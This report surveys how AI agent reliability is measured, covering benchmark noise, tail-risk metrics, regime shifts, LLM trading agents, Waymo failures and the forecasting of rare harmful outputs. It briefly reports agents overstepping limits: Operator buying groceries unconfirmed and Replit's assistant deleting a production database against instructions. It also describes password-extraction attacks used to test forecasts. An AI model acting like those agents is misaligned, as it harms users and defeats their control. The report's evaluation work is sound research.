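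With typical noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 benchmark runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Many published improvements are only a few points and come from a single run.

Repetition reduces this noise but not the uncertainty that comes from having only a limited number of tasks. Suppose a benchmark has *M* tasks drawn at random from all the tasks an agent might face, and the agent attempts each one *N* times. If *ρ* is the agent's chance of completing a given task, the variance of its measured success rate is

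Var(*ρ*)/*M* + E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)]/(*NM*).

The left-hand term comes from differences between tasks and doesn't depend on *N*. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is 4 points for both X and Y. Five attempts at each task reduce it to 1.8 points for X, but it stays at 4 for Y, because repeating a task that always has the same result adds no information. For this reason, *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, calculates its confidence intervals over tasks instead of runs.

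The formula also assumes that the benchmark's tasks resemble the ones the agent will face in use. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, just as using daily prices couldn't add a second regime to the pegged peso's record.

A better average can hide tasks that got worse. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 507 business tasks in five settings, before and after extra training. The average success rate rose in every setting, including from 47.9 to 62.4 percent in banking support. But the measured success rate fell on 126 of the tasks. Some of those drops were probably noise, since only 164 tasks showed a statistically clear change in either direction.

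### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made the broadest attempt so far to measure what an average leaves out. They defined twelve metrics in four dimensions:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats and tool names change, or when the user words the request differently.
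- **Predictability** covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.
- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as charging the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

The final version of the study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while an early version covered 14. The researchers used GAIA's 165 validation tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 other airline tasks that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. In separate tests, the researchers injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2, changed the format of the tools and data, and gave the agents five rewordings of each request.

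Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Calibration improved noticeably, but agents that could solve a task still often failed it on some attempts.

On the Princeton dashboard, most agents scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed, and 12 of the 15 kept at least 95 percent of their normal accuracy despite the faults. Rewording the request lowered scores more, to between 0.76 and 0.96. The high fault scores are less surprising if faults strike each attempt independently, because an agent that tries a tool three times then has only a 0.8 percent chance of failing all three times. A real outage, however, can last for hours and affect every copy of an agent at once.

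The slow progress is also partly due to how the metrics work. The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Robustness ranged only from 0.84 to 0.99 across the agents, so a third of the score had little room to improve. Outcome consistency for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that never completes the task scores 1, and one that completes it half the time scores 0. A model that begins to solve hard tasks some of the time therefore becomes more useful, but its consistency score falls. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completed only 16.7 percent of its tasks but had one of the higher scores for outcome consistency, 0.80. It also scored a perfect 1.00 for handling faults, because the faults did not lower its already poor accuracy.

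So the study is good evidence that an agent with a high success rate can still get different results when it repeats a task. Its evidence that reliability has stalled is weaker, especially because it used only two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would have only a slightly lower average score. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

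### Why pass-or-fail scores can't show a tail

It might seem that developers could capture the tail by reporting expected shortfall alongside the success rate. With pass-or-fail scores, this adds nothing.

Give each failed run a loss of 1 and each successful run a loss of 0, and let *p* be the share of runs that fail. To find the expected shortfall over the worst fraction *q*, sort the runs from worst to best and average the losses in that fraction. If *p* is at least *q*, the fraction consists entirely of failures, so the average loss is 1. If *p* is smaller than *q*, the fraction contains all the failures, which make up *p*/*q* of it, and the rest are successes with no loss. Therefore

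expected shortfall = min(1, *p*/*q*).

This depends only on *p*, which the success rate already gives us. If *q* is 5 percent, agents that fail in 1 and 2 percent of runs have expected shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.4, so they rank in the same order as they do by success rate. Agents that fail in 10 and 40 percent of runs both have an expected shortfall of 1, which hides a large difference that the average shows.

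Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, calls this kind of result criterion collapse, meaning that optimizing one measure automatically optimizes another. Earlier papers had proved it for expected shortfall and for distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst average loss over all data distributions within a fixed distance of the original. Holland extends it to many other measures, including quantiles such as VaR. With pass-or-fail losses, the model with the lowest failure rate is optimal on all of them. Scoring each loss with a utility function *f* doesn't distinguish models with the same failure rate *p* either, because the average score is *f*(0) + *p*(*f*(1) − *f*(0)), which depends only on *p*.

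The result applies when we treat each run as a case. If each task is a case instead, and its loss is the agent's failure rate on that task, expected shortfall can distinguish agents with equal averages. Agents X and Y have the same average, but their expected shortfall over the worst 20 percent of tasks is 0.2 for X and 1 for Y. Developers could also treat each customer type or month as a case.

A tail measure needs a loss for each run that reflects how bad the failure was. A pass-or-fail grader would count one failure for each of two 2025 incidents that Rabanser and colleagues mention. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, bought groceries without the user's confirmation, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

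Some researchers give partial credit. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, divide each task into three to six parts and weight them by importance. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, while on document processing it hardly changed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) scores the finished work on a continuous scale and repeats one coding task 52 times for each pairing it tests. These scores distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, but they don't go below zero, so an agent that does nothing gets the same score as one that destroys the customer's files.

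The Princeton safety metrics come closer, because they grade violations as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. However, the combined safety score is still an average, since it equals 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations. Suppose one agent commits a violation of severity 1 in 1 percent of tasks, and another commits a violation of severity 0.25 in 4 percent. Both score 0.99, and counting violations would make the first agent look safer. The first agent has the worse tail, with an expected shortfall over the worst 1 percent of tasks of 1, compared with 0.25 for the second.

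Even with graded losses, a tail measure may not change which model ranks best. Holland shows that for some classifiers trained on graded losses, minimizing certain tail-sensitive measures still leads to the lowest error rate.

Grading also can't help with failures that never occur in the test. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs. If none of them contains a catastrophe, and the runs are independent, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of 2.3 percent on the probability of a catastrophe per run. If an agent always does the same thing on a given task, the test provides only 26 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 11 percent.

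### Perturbation and regime shift

A perturbation changes how a task looks but keeps its rules, so the correct result stays the same. A customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or a database might list its columns in a new order. A regime shift changes the rules, so an action that used to be right becomes wrong.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) alters requests in ways that must leave the required final state unchanged. The milder changes replaced words with synonyms, altered date formats or reordered the customer's conditions. The stronger ones also added irrelevant details, paraphrased the request or had the customer correct something partway through. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 96.9 percent of runs with the original wording and 88.1 percent with the stronger changes, so the failure rate nearly quadrupled. GPT-4o did about as badly on the altered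 requests.

Those models are old, and the test was small. The percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs, spread over only 20 tasks. Rewording can therefore matter, but the test doesn't show how much it affects current agents. The Princeton results for newer models suggest that rewording still matters, although the latest models generally show modest improvements.

| Measure | What changes in the test | Repeats in the same conditions | Perturbation | Regime shift |
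|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^*k* | Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Princeton consistency metrics | Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Princeton robustness metrics | Wording, formats, tool faults | No | Yes | No |
| Princeton predictability metrics | Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Princeton safety metrics | Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| ReliabilityBench | Wording, added details, tool faults | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the possible faults Gupta lists, stale data comes closest to a regime shift because the agent receives believable information that is no longer true. But the correct final state does not change.

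If an airline has always refunded cheap tickets within 24 hours and then stops, an agent that has learned to issue these refunds could pass every test in the table and still pay out money the airline no longer owes. It would cope with an unusual request, a renamed refund tool and a temporary fault, but not with the new policy. If the reference solutions still follow the old policy, the benchmark will mark an agent wrong for correctly refusing a refund, and developers who choose agents by score will prefer the one that keeps paying. Finding this problem requires a test that changes both the policy and the grader.

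Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations at regular intervals, since an agent's reliability may decline as conditions change from those in the original test. Repeating an evaluation can reveal a shift after it has happened, if someone updates the tasks.

### When an average is enough

Averages remain popular for good reasons. They take little compute to measure, since a single run of SWE-Bench-Verified is usually enough to detect a 10-point improvement. They are also easier to compare than pass^*k* scores, which depend on the choice of *k*, or overall reliability scores, which depend on the choice and weighting of metrics.

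An average score can also help predict other qualities. In the Princeton study, the most capable models from each company followed the rules best. In *Accuracy on the Line*, image models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on new data too.

If failures are mild, the average is often all a user needs. A programmer who reviews an agent's code before using it can easily discard a bad suggestion. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants became so widely used despite being unreliable. They warn that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

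Failures also have to be independent for the average to be a good guide to the total cost. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and fails on 10 percent of them, and each failure costs $5 to fix. If the failures are independent, the daily cost averages $500 with a standard deviation of about $47, so it rarely goes above $600. Suppose instead that all the failures come from one cause, which occurs on one day in ten and makes every request fail. The average is still $500, but the cost is zero on nine days out of ten and $5,000 on the other. The agent would get a perfect score if it were evaluated on any of the nine good days.

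## How do AI systems perform when conditions change?

Researchers have studied changing conditions mainly by having AI agents trade through different kinds of market and by altering the rules of a task partway through without telling the agent. Evidence from everyday use is scarcer, but Waymo's driverless taxis have a long safety record and some well-documented failures in unusual conditions.

### Trading in a single rising market

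Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, gave each agent $1 million of imaginary money to invest in shares of large American companies from June 2025 to June 2026. The agents were built on five language models and made a decision every two weeks. It was an easy year, in which the index rose 27 percent and never fell more than 8.9 percent from a peak. One agent with all its optional parts, such as news and memory, returned about 25 percent, and its largest fall was 4.1 percent.

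Qu and Chen argue that a market like this rewards recklessness. They report that the configurations with the best raw returns took the most risk, as we would expect if the score reflects almost none of the tail risk. However, their evidence is limited. Their extreme example had a Sharpe ratio of 9.82, but it completed only 5 of the 26 rounds, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much risk it took. Among versions of the main agent with parts removed, the largest fall ranged only from 3.2 to 4.7 percent.

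The simulation's limits on trades kept a change in the agent's behavior from showing up in its results. When Qu and Chen stripped the agent down to its basic workflow, it did about half as much analysis and proposed larger trades than any other version. Its returns and losses hardly changed, because caps on each position cut the trades back. Qu and Chen think the caps also explain why the agents' losses were so small, but they never removed the caps alone to check.

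AI trading agents can rank very differently when the market changes. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 large American stocks in a falling market from January to April 2025 and a rising one from May to August. Every agent did worse than buying and holding the stocks in the falling market and better in the rising one. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, went from last place to first. Each period lasted only four months, so some of the change in ranking could be luck.

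### Separating exposure from skill

The most thorough trading test so far is rta-bench-1. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) used it to run six models 91 times over three periods. After every fifth trading day, the agents chose from shares of 56 large American companies. They could hold at most ten and paid realistic trading costs. In half of the conditions, they saw code names and day numbers instead of company names and dates, which made it harder to recognize the period.

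An agent can beat its rivals just by holding more shares in a year when shares go up. To separate this from skill, Wang used a standard method from finance, a regression of each agent's daily returns on the returns of four simple portfolios, called factors:

agent's return − Treasury bill return = *α* + *b*₁(market) + *b*₂(size) + *b*₃(growth) + *b*₄(momentum) + noise.

The market factor is the return on an S&P 500 fund minus the return on Treasury bills. The size factor is the return on small companies minus the return on that fund, and the growth factor is the return on the Nasdaq 100 minus the return on the same fund. The momentum factor compares shares that have recently done well with shares that have recently done badly. Each coefficient *b* measures an exposure, and *α*, or alpha, is the part of the return that the exposures don't explain.

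Suppose Treasury bills return 2 percent in a year and the market returns 12 percent. An agent that keeps 60 percent of its money in a market fund and the rest in bills returns 8 percent, which is 6 points more than bills. Its market coefficient is 0.6, so the market explains all 6 of those points (0.6 × 10) and its alpha is zero. A second agent with the same exposure and a return of 9 percent would have an alpha of 1 percent.

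None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the four factors accounted for 78 percent of the return, with gains and losses both measured by absolute size. Any single run is weak evidence, because a year of daily returns is so noisy that only an alpha of about 14 percent would have been detectable. The average alpha across all the runs, which is stronger evidence, was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.7 to 0.1.

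Wang also checked individual trades by replacing each stock an agent bought or sold with a random stock from the same industry on the same day. On average, the real trades ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th expected from agents with no skill.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Range of the six models' average returns | Average share of money in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
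| 2026 rally | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% |
| 2022 bear market | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% |
| 2020 crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% |

The agents lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they held so much cash, which then lowered their returns in 2026. Their other exposures also helped in one year and hurt in another. Most agents avoided growth companies, which saved them money in 2022 but gained them little in 2026.

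The 2020 crash shows how the agents reacted to a sudden change. On average, they had 69 percent of their money in stocks when the market peaked on 19 February, 14 percent at the bottom on 23 March, and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Selling low and buying back late cost them money, but this is a different problem from hidden tail risk. Lo's fund that bought more shares as the price fell was in effect selling insurance. Agents that sell as prices fall do roughly the reverse, which costs money in a quick rebound but limits losses in a long decline.

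The agents' training data probably also covered these crashes. When one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was prompted to recall how individual shares moved in 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. This recall didn't improve its forecasts. Still, the results for 2020 and 2022 can't show how the agents would react to a crisis unlike any in their training data.

### Do agents seek out risk?

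Wang's results are evidence against a general tendency among language models to seek hidden risk. In that separate study, three models traded in accounts with different rules. The instructions told them that one account allowed positions worth up to twice their money, but no model borrowed in any run. Their positions in that account averaged 47 percent of their money.

The study also tested the models with short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Short selling raised their returns by 9.0 percentage points in 2022 compared with only buying, but lowered them by 14.4 points in 2020, when the models bet against the market after it had already crashed.

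These agents had little reason to take hidden risks. Nobody had trained them on trading profits or selected the most profitable ones, and they couldn't sell options. The study therefore shows how general-purpose models behave before anyone selects them for returns. A search that rewards high returns could still find a strategy like that of Capital Decimation Partners, even if the model running the search trades cautiously itself.

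An agent can also take on a risk without identifying it. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) had models divide money among 51 American shares every hour for about a trading week. Their stated reasons covered each company but not how strongly some of the shares moved together, and an automatic risk check cut the positions back. A portfolio like this looks diversified, but a shock can hit all of the shares together. A week of trading is too short to measure what the mistake would cost.

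### Searching for the best strategy

Selection is much stronger when an AI system invents many strategies and keeps the best. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, had GPT-4.1 design 100 strategies for trading US stocks. The system scored them on data from 2017 to 2021, then tested the best one on data from 2022 to 2025.

The winning strategy traded shares based on recent price swings and trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69 in the first period, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding all the shares. In the second period, its ratio fell to 0.18 and it gained 4.7 percent in four years, while buying and holding had a ratio of 0.60 and gained 40.8 percent. On the same task, the Sharpe ratio of Claude Sonnet 5's best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

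Some of this is the optimizer's curse. If *N* strategies have no skill and their measured Sharpe ratios vary with standard deviation *s*, the best one should have a ratio of about

*s* × [(1 − *γ*) *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* *z*(1 − 1/(*N*e))],

where *γ* is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and *z*(*x*) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *x*. Gencay's system counted 102 trials, including a few reference strategies, which makes the bracket about 2.54. The trials' ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48, so luck alone should produce a winner with a ratio of about 1.21. With the same spread, the figure would be 0.75 for ten trials and 1.55 for a thousand. The actual winner's 1.69 was above 1.21, but not by enough to meet Gencay's standard of evidence.

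Gencay also tried a common check for overfitting, which splits the 2017–2021 data into blocks, picks the best strategy on half of them and then ranks it on the other half. The estimated chance that the winner would fall below the median was only 1 percent. The check gave no warning because it only measures whether a strategy keeps its rank, and this one could stay near the top of a mostly unprofitable group without making much money. It also uses no data from after 2021, so it couldn't have detected a later change.

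Testing a strategy on later data won't reveal a flaw if those data contain the same flaw. Gencay planted a strategy that secretly used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, and it passed every statistical test, even though its profits depended entirely on a leak that would never exist in a real market.

Wang found a more realistic version of this problem in simulated trading on company headlines. A simple trading rule gained 0.32 percent per trade when the simulation matched news to prices by date, because the rule could trade at the 4 p.m. close on news that came out that evening. When the simulation showed each headline only after its publication time, the rule lost 0.07 percent per trade. An optimizer working in the first simulation would have favoured the rule, but the profits would have disappeared in real trading.

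### When the rules change without notice

Markets change in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what went wrong. Other researchers build small artificial worlds, change one rule and compare the results with those from a world where the rule stays the same.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent with cases described by several numbers. For each case, the agent chooses one of four actions, and a hidden rule determines which is best. The agent can make up its own cases to learn the rule. Partway through, one of the factors in the rule is replaced by another, and a second factor starts to work in the opposite direction. The agent gets no warning, but its scores fall if it keeps following the old rule.

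Eight models performed a task whose rule changed partway through. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67, and GPT-6 Sol scored 62. Scores were 6.2 points higher on average when the rule never changed. That difference understates the effect of the change because it covers the whole task, including the part before the change, and includes two weak models that never learned the first rule. The other six models lost 26.9 points on average immediately after the change. By the end, each had recovered only partly and was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level.

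Wang and colleagues asked the agents to describe the rule before and after the change. In 36 percent of the relevant cases, an agent gave the same description both times. Agents were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than that the effect of a familiar one had reversed. Forcing them to experiment more raised the number of experiments by more than half, but the average score fell by 2 points. The benchmark makes the task somewhat harder than it would be in practice, because agents can't look back at the cases they have already decided.

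*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests agents on everyday software tasks. An agent has three groups of tools for scheduling meetings. All three do the same job, but only one works at any time. The working group first changes after 15 turns. After 40 turns, Ye makes three copies of the session. In one copy nothing changes, in another the original group starts working again, and in the third the agent has to switch to a group that has never worked before. Because the copies share a history, any large difference between them comes from the change. The table shows the percentage of turns in which each agent completed its task.

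| Model | No change | Original group works again | New group works |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |

MiMo never failed when nothing changed, but it failed 40 percent of the time when it had to use a new group. Someone who tested only the stable version would have had no reason to prefer GPT-5.5.

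GPT-5.5 performed best under changed conditions mainly because it kept calling several groups of tools in the same turn, so at least one call usually worked. In the stable version, most of those extra calls were unnecessary. If a developer trained the agent to finish tasks with as few calls as possible, its score would rise while conditions stayed the same, but it would lose its protection against a change, a selected exposure much like policy A's. Ye didn't test this, but a developer could easily do it by accident while trying to save time and money.

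Ye told the agents to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure, which helped the stronger models. Ye scored each model by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the group that worked in each period after a change. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models hardly improved.

Agents may also adapt better if they keep track of why they believe something. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes down rules about its surroundings, tests them, and drops them when new evidence contradicts them. In one experiment, the agent played 40 rounds of a simple game in which it had to find the key that opens a door, and the correct key changed after round 20. In the easiest version, the agent succeeded in 83 percent of rounds before the change and 78 percent after it. An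 agent that learned no rules succeeded in 48 percent before and 50 percent after. In the two harder versions, the learning agent did better after the change, partly because it had spent many of the early rounds on experiments. There was no comparison series in which the key stayed the same, so we can't tell how much the change itself affected the agent's success rate.

In all these tests, mistakes do little harm. An agent can try the wrong key several times and still do well over 40 rounds. Fast learning helps much less when the first mistake is catastrophic, as it was for LJM's investors.

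### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo's record shows that a system can truly perform well on average and still be at risk of serious trouble in unusual conditions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers. The result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but such a large difference over that many miles is very unlikely to be luck.

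On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. The company then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

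A power cut in San Francisco had caused a different kind of failure a year earlier. On 20 December 2025, about 130,000 homes and businesses lost electricity, and traffic lights went dark in much of the city. Waymo cars stopped in the road and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person at the company to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests piled up, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

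A remote team that helps driverless cars might be able to answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day it gets about five a minute, from cars with unrelated problems, so the cars hardly ever wait. In a blackout it gets 100 a minute, because many cars need help at once, as depositors do in a bank run. After ten minutes, 800 requests would be waiting, and a car that joined the queue would wait 40 minutes. Each car works properly, so testing one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal the problem.

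The freeway incident is probably a simpler case of cars with the same software making the same mistake. Human drivers misread road closures too, but not all in the same way. The 270 million miles are excellent evidence about ordinary driving but much weaker evidence about citywide blackouts, because the cars share software and those on the road in San Francisco that day all went through the same blackout.

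Shared software also lets a company correct a mistake in every car at once. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give the whole fleet information about outages so that cars could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

The safety statistic counts crashes with injuries, so it misses both of these failures. A car that blocks a junction hurts nobody directly, though it might delay an ambulance. It is harder to say whether optimization led Waymo to take on this risk. Asking a person for confirmation probably made the cars safer on ordinary days, and a small remote team is cheaper than a large one, so Waymo would have had both safety and budget reasons to choose this arrangement. That is a guess about Waymo's incentives, and the incident doesn't prove it.

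### Does optimizing in calm conditions make later losses worse?

None of these studies tests this directly. Doing so would require optimizing identical agents by different amounts under stable conditions, then changing the conditions and comparing the agents' losses. No published experiment on AI agents appears to have done this.

Gencay's study comes closest, because it includes searches of different sizes. Besides the search with 100 candidates, GPT-4.1 ran five short searches of 18 trials each. The winners of the short searches had Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70 in 2022–2025, much better than the 0.18 of the long search's winner. We would expect this if longer searches find strategies that depend more on the conditions of the period they search. But there was only one long search with this model, and the short searches all ended with a different type of strategy from the long one.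 The 95 percent confidence interval for the long search's winner runs from −0.80 to 1.14, which includes the ratios of all five short-search winners.

Wang's tests of different instructions allow another rough comparison. GPT-5.6 Luna traded with its usual instructions, four risk rules, or an order to keep at least 30 or 50 percent of its money in cash.

| Instructions | Return in 2022, compared with usual | Return in 2020, compared with usual |
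|---|---|---|
| Four risk rules | +12.6 points | −25.5 points |
| At least 30% cash | +11.9 points | −21.4 points |
| At least 50% cash | +24.3 points | −24.8 points |

Someone who chose among these by their 2020 results, when the market ended the year well up, would keep the usual instructions. In a market like that of 2022, the agent would do 24.3 points worse than if it had kept half its money in cash. Someone who chose by the 2022 results would pick the 50 percent rule and give up 24.8 points in a year like 2020. These figures come from only two runs in each period, and the losses are far from ruinous. They show that choosing by one period's results changes how much an agent depends on the market, but they don't show that more optimization would make a rare disaster worse.

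## Can rare failures be forecast from ordinary test results?

If a developer tests an AI model on 1,000 inputs and sees no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. That would still allow three million failures in a billion uses. To learn more from the same amount of testing, researchers either extrapolate from near-failures or concentrate their tests on inputs where the model is likely to fail.

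### Extending a line

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the main extrapolation method for language models. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Each prompt therefore has a probability *p* of getting a harmful answer, and *p* measures how close the prompt comes to causing a failure even if no failures occur in the test. A developer can calculate *p* for a particular harmful sentence directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

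Jones and colleagues convert *p* into a risk score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1 percent and 0.4 for 50 percent. They then rank the test prompts by score. If there are *m* prompts, they estimate that a fraction *i*/(*m* + 1) of all prompts would score above the *i*-th highest. Let *S*(*τ*) be the fraction that score above *τ*. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

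ln *S*(*τ*) = *aτ* + *b*,

and extend it. Setting *S* equal to 1/*n* gives the score that one prompt in *n* should exceed, which is −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. This is the forecast for the riskiest of *n* prompts in deployment.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three standard distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel, ln *S* is almost a straight line far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues argue informally that risk scores should behave this way, but the performance of the forecasts is better evidence.

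Researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and tested them on Claude models of the time. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest risk from any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

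The method is usually informative but sometimes badly wrong. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining forecasts were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a key piece of information. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

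Forecasts like these also help with risk that can't be seen from any single prompt. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

These forecasts assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues left changes in the distribution to later work.

### A kind of input that the test missed

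Suppose a system's risk scores follow ln *S*(*τ*) = −2*τ*, and it causes an accident whenever the score is above 10. The highest of 1,000 test scores should be near ln(1,000)/2, or about 3.5. Extrapolating the line to a million inputs in deployment puts the highest score near ln(1,000,000)/2, or about 6.9, well short of 10, and the expected number of accidents at about 0.002.

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is of a different kind, which scores 12. A test of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of containing none of these. A deployment of a million inputs contains about 100 of them, and each causes an accident. The forecast is too low by a factor of nearly 50,000, although the ordinary inputs fit the line perfectly.

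Fitting a better curve to the ten highest scores wouldn't help, because all ten come from ordinary inputs. The developer would need about 30,000 test inputs to have a 95 percent chance of including even one dangerous input. If the test did include one, the developer would observe the failure directly and wouldn't need to forecast it.

### Noise, tail shape and missing inputs

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast's error into three main parts.

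One source of error is noise from fitting a line to a few random scores. Apart from a scale factor, this noise has the same distribution for every model. With ten scores, it makes the forecast too high on average, because the highest of 1,000 scores tends to be further into the tail than the method assumes, so the fitted line climbs too quickly. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that the average forecast in the invented example would be about 8.3, while the highest of a million ordinary scores averages 7.2. This bias may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

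Another part comes from the shape of the tail. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, one in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A straight line through those points gives a forecast of 5.4 for one in a million, above the true figure of 4.75. For a heavier tail, where *S*(*τ*) is 1/*τ*², the same procedure gives 96, far below the true figure of 1,000.

The last part of the error comes from kinds of input that appear in deployment but not in the test, and it always lowers the forecast. In the invented example, the tail of ordinary scores is exactly straight, so its shape adds no error. The noise adds 1.1 on average and the missing inputs subtract 4.8, so the forecast is 8.3, which is 3.7 below the true maximum of 12. The gap would be larger if the noise didn't happen to offset part of the error from the missing inputs.

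Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts to a chatbot that moderation software had marked as toxic. They based the risk score on the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. They used eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and forecast from 44 prompts at a time. For all eleven, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and this ratio showed no clear trend with model size.

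Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and the score concerns only one word, but the contrast with Jones and colleagues' results is still informative. Their prompts on each question came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably quite similar. Real users' prompts are more varied, so a test is more likely to miss a rare kind.

### Training a model to fail predictably

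If a model's results on common inputs carry little information about its results on rare ones, no method can reliably forecast the rare results from the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set. They used the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

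A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a run without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure under study rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

That failure was leaking a password that the model had instructions to keep secret. Each prompt tried to extract the password. About 0.3 percent of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimized against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. For passwords not used in training, the squared error of the forecasts fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less and correcting the original forecasts afterwards each reduced the error by a factor of less than 6.

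The new method's advantage was smaller in a simple game in which an agent has to avoid traps. The method reduced the error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for higher reward reduced it by a factor of 15. Adding a correction to the forecasts raised these factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

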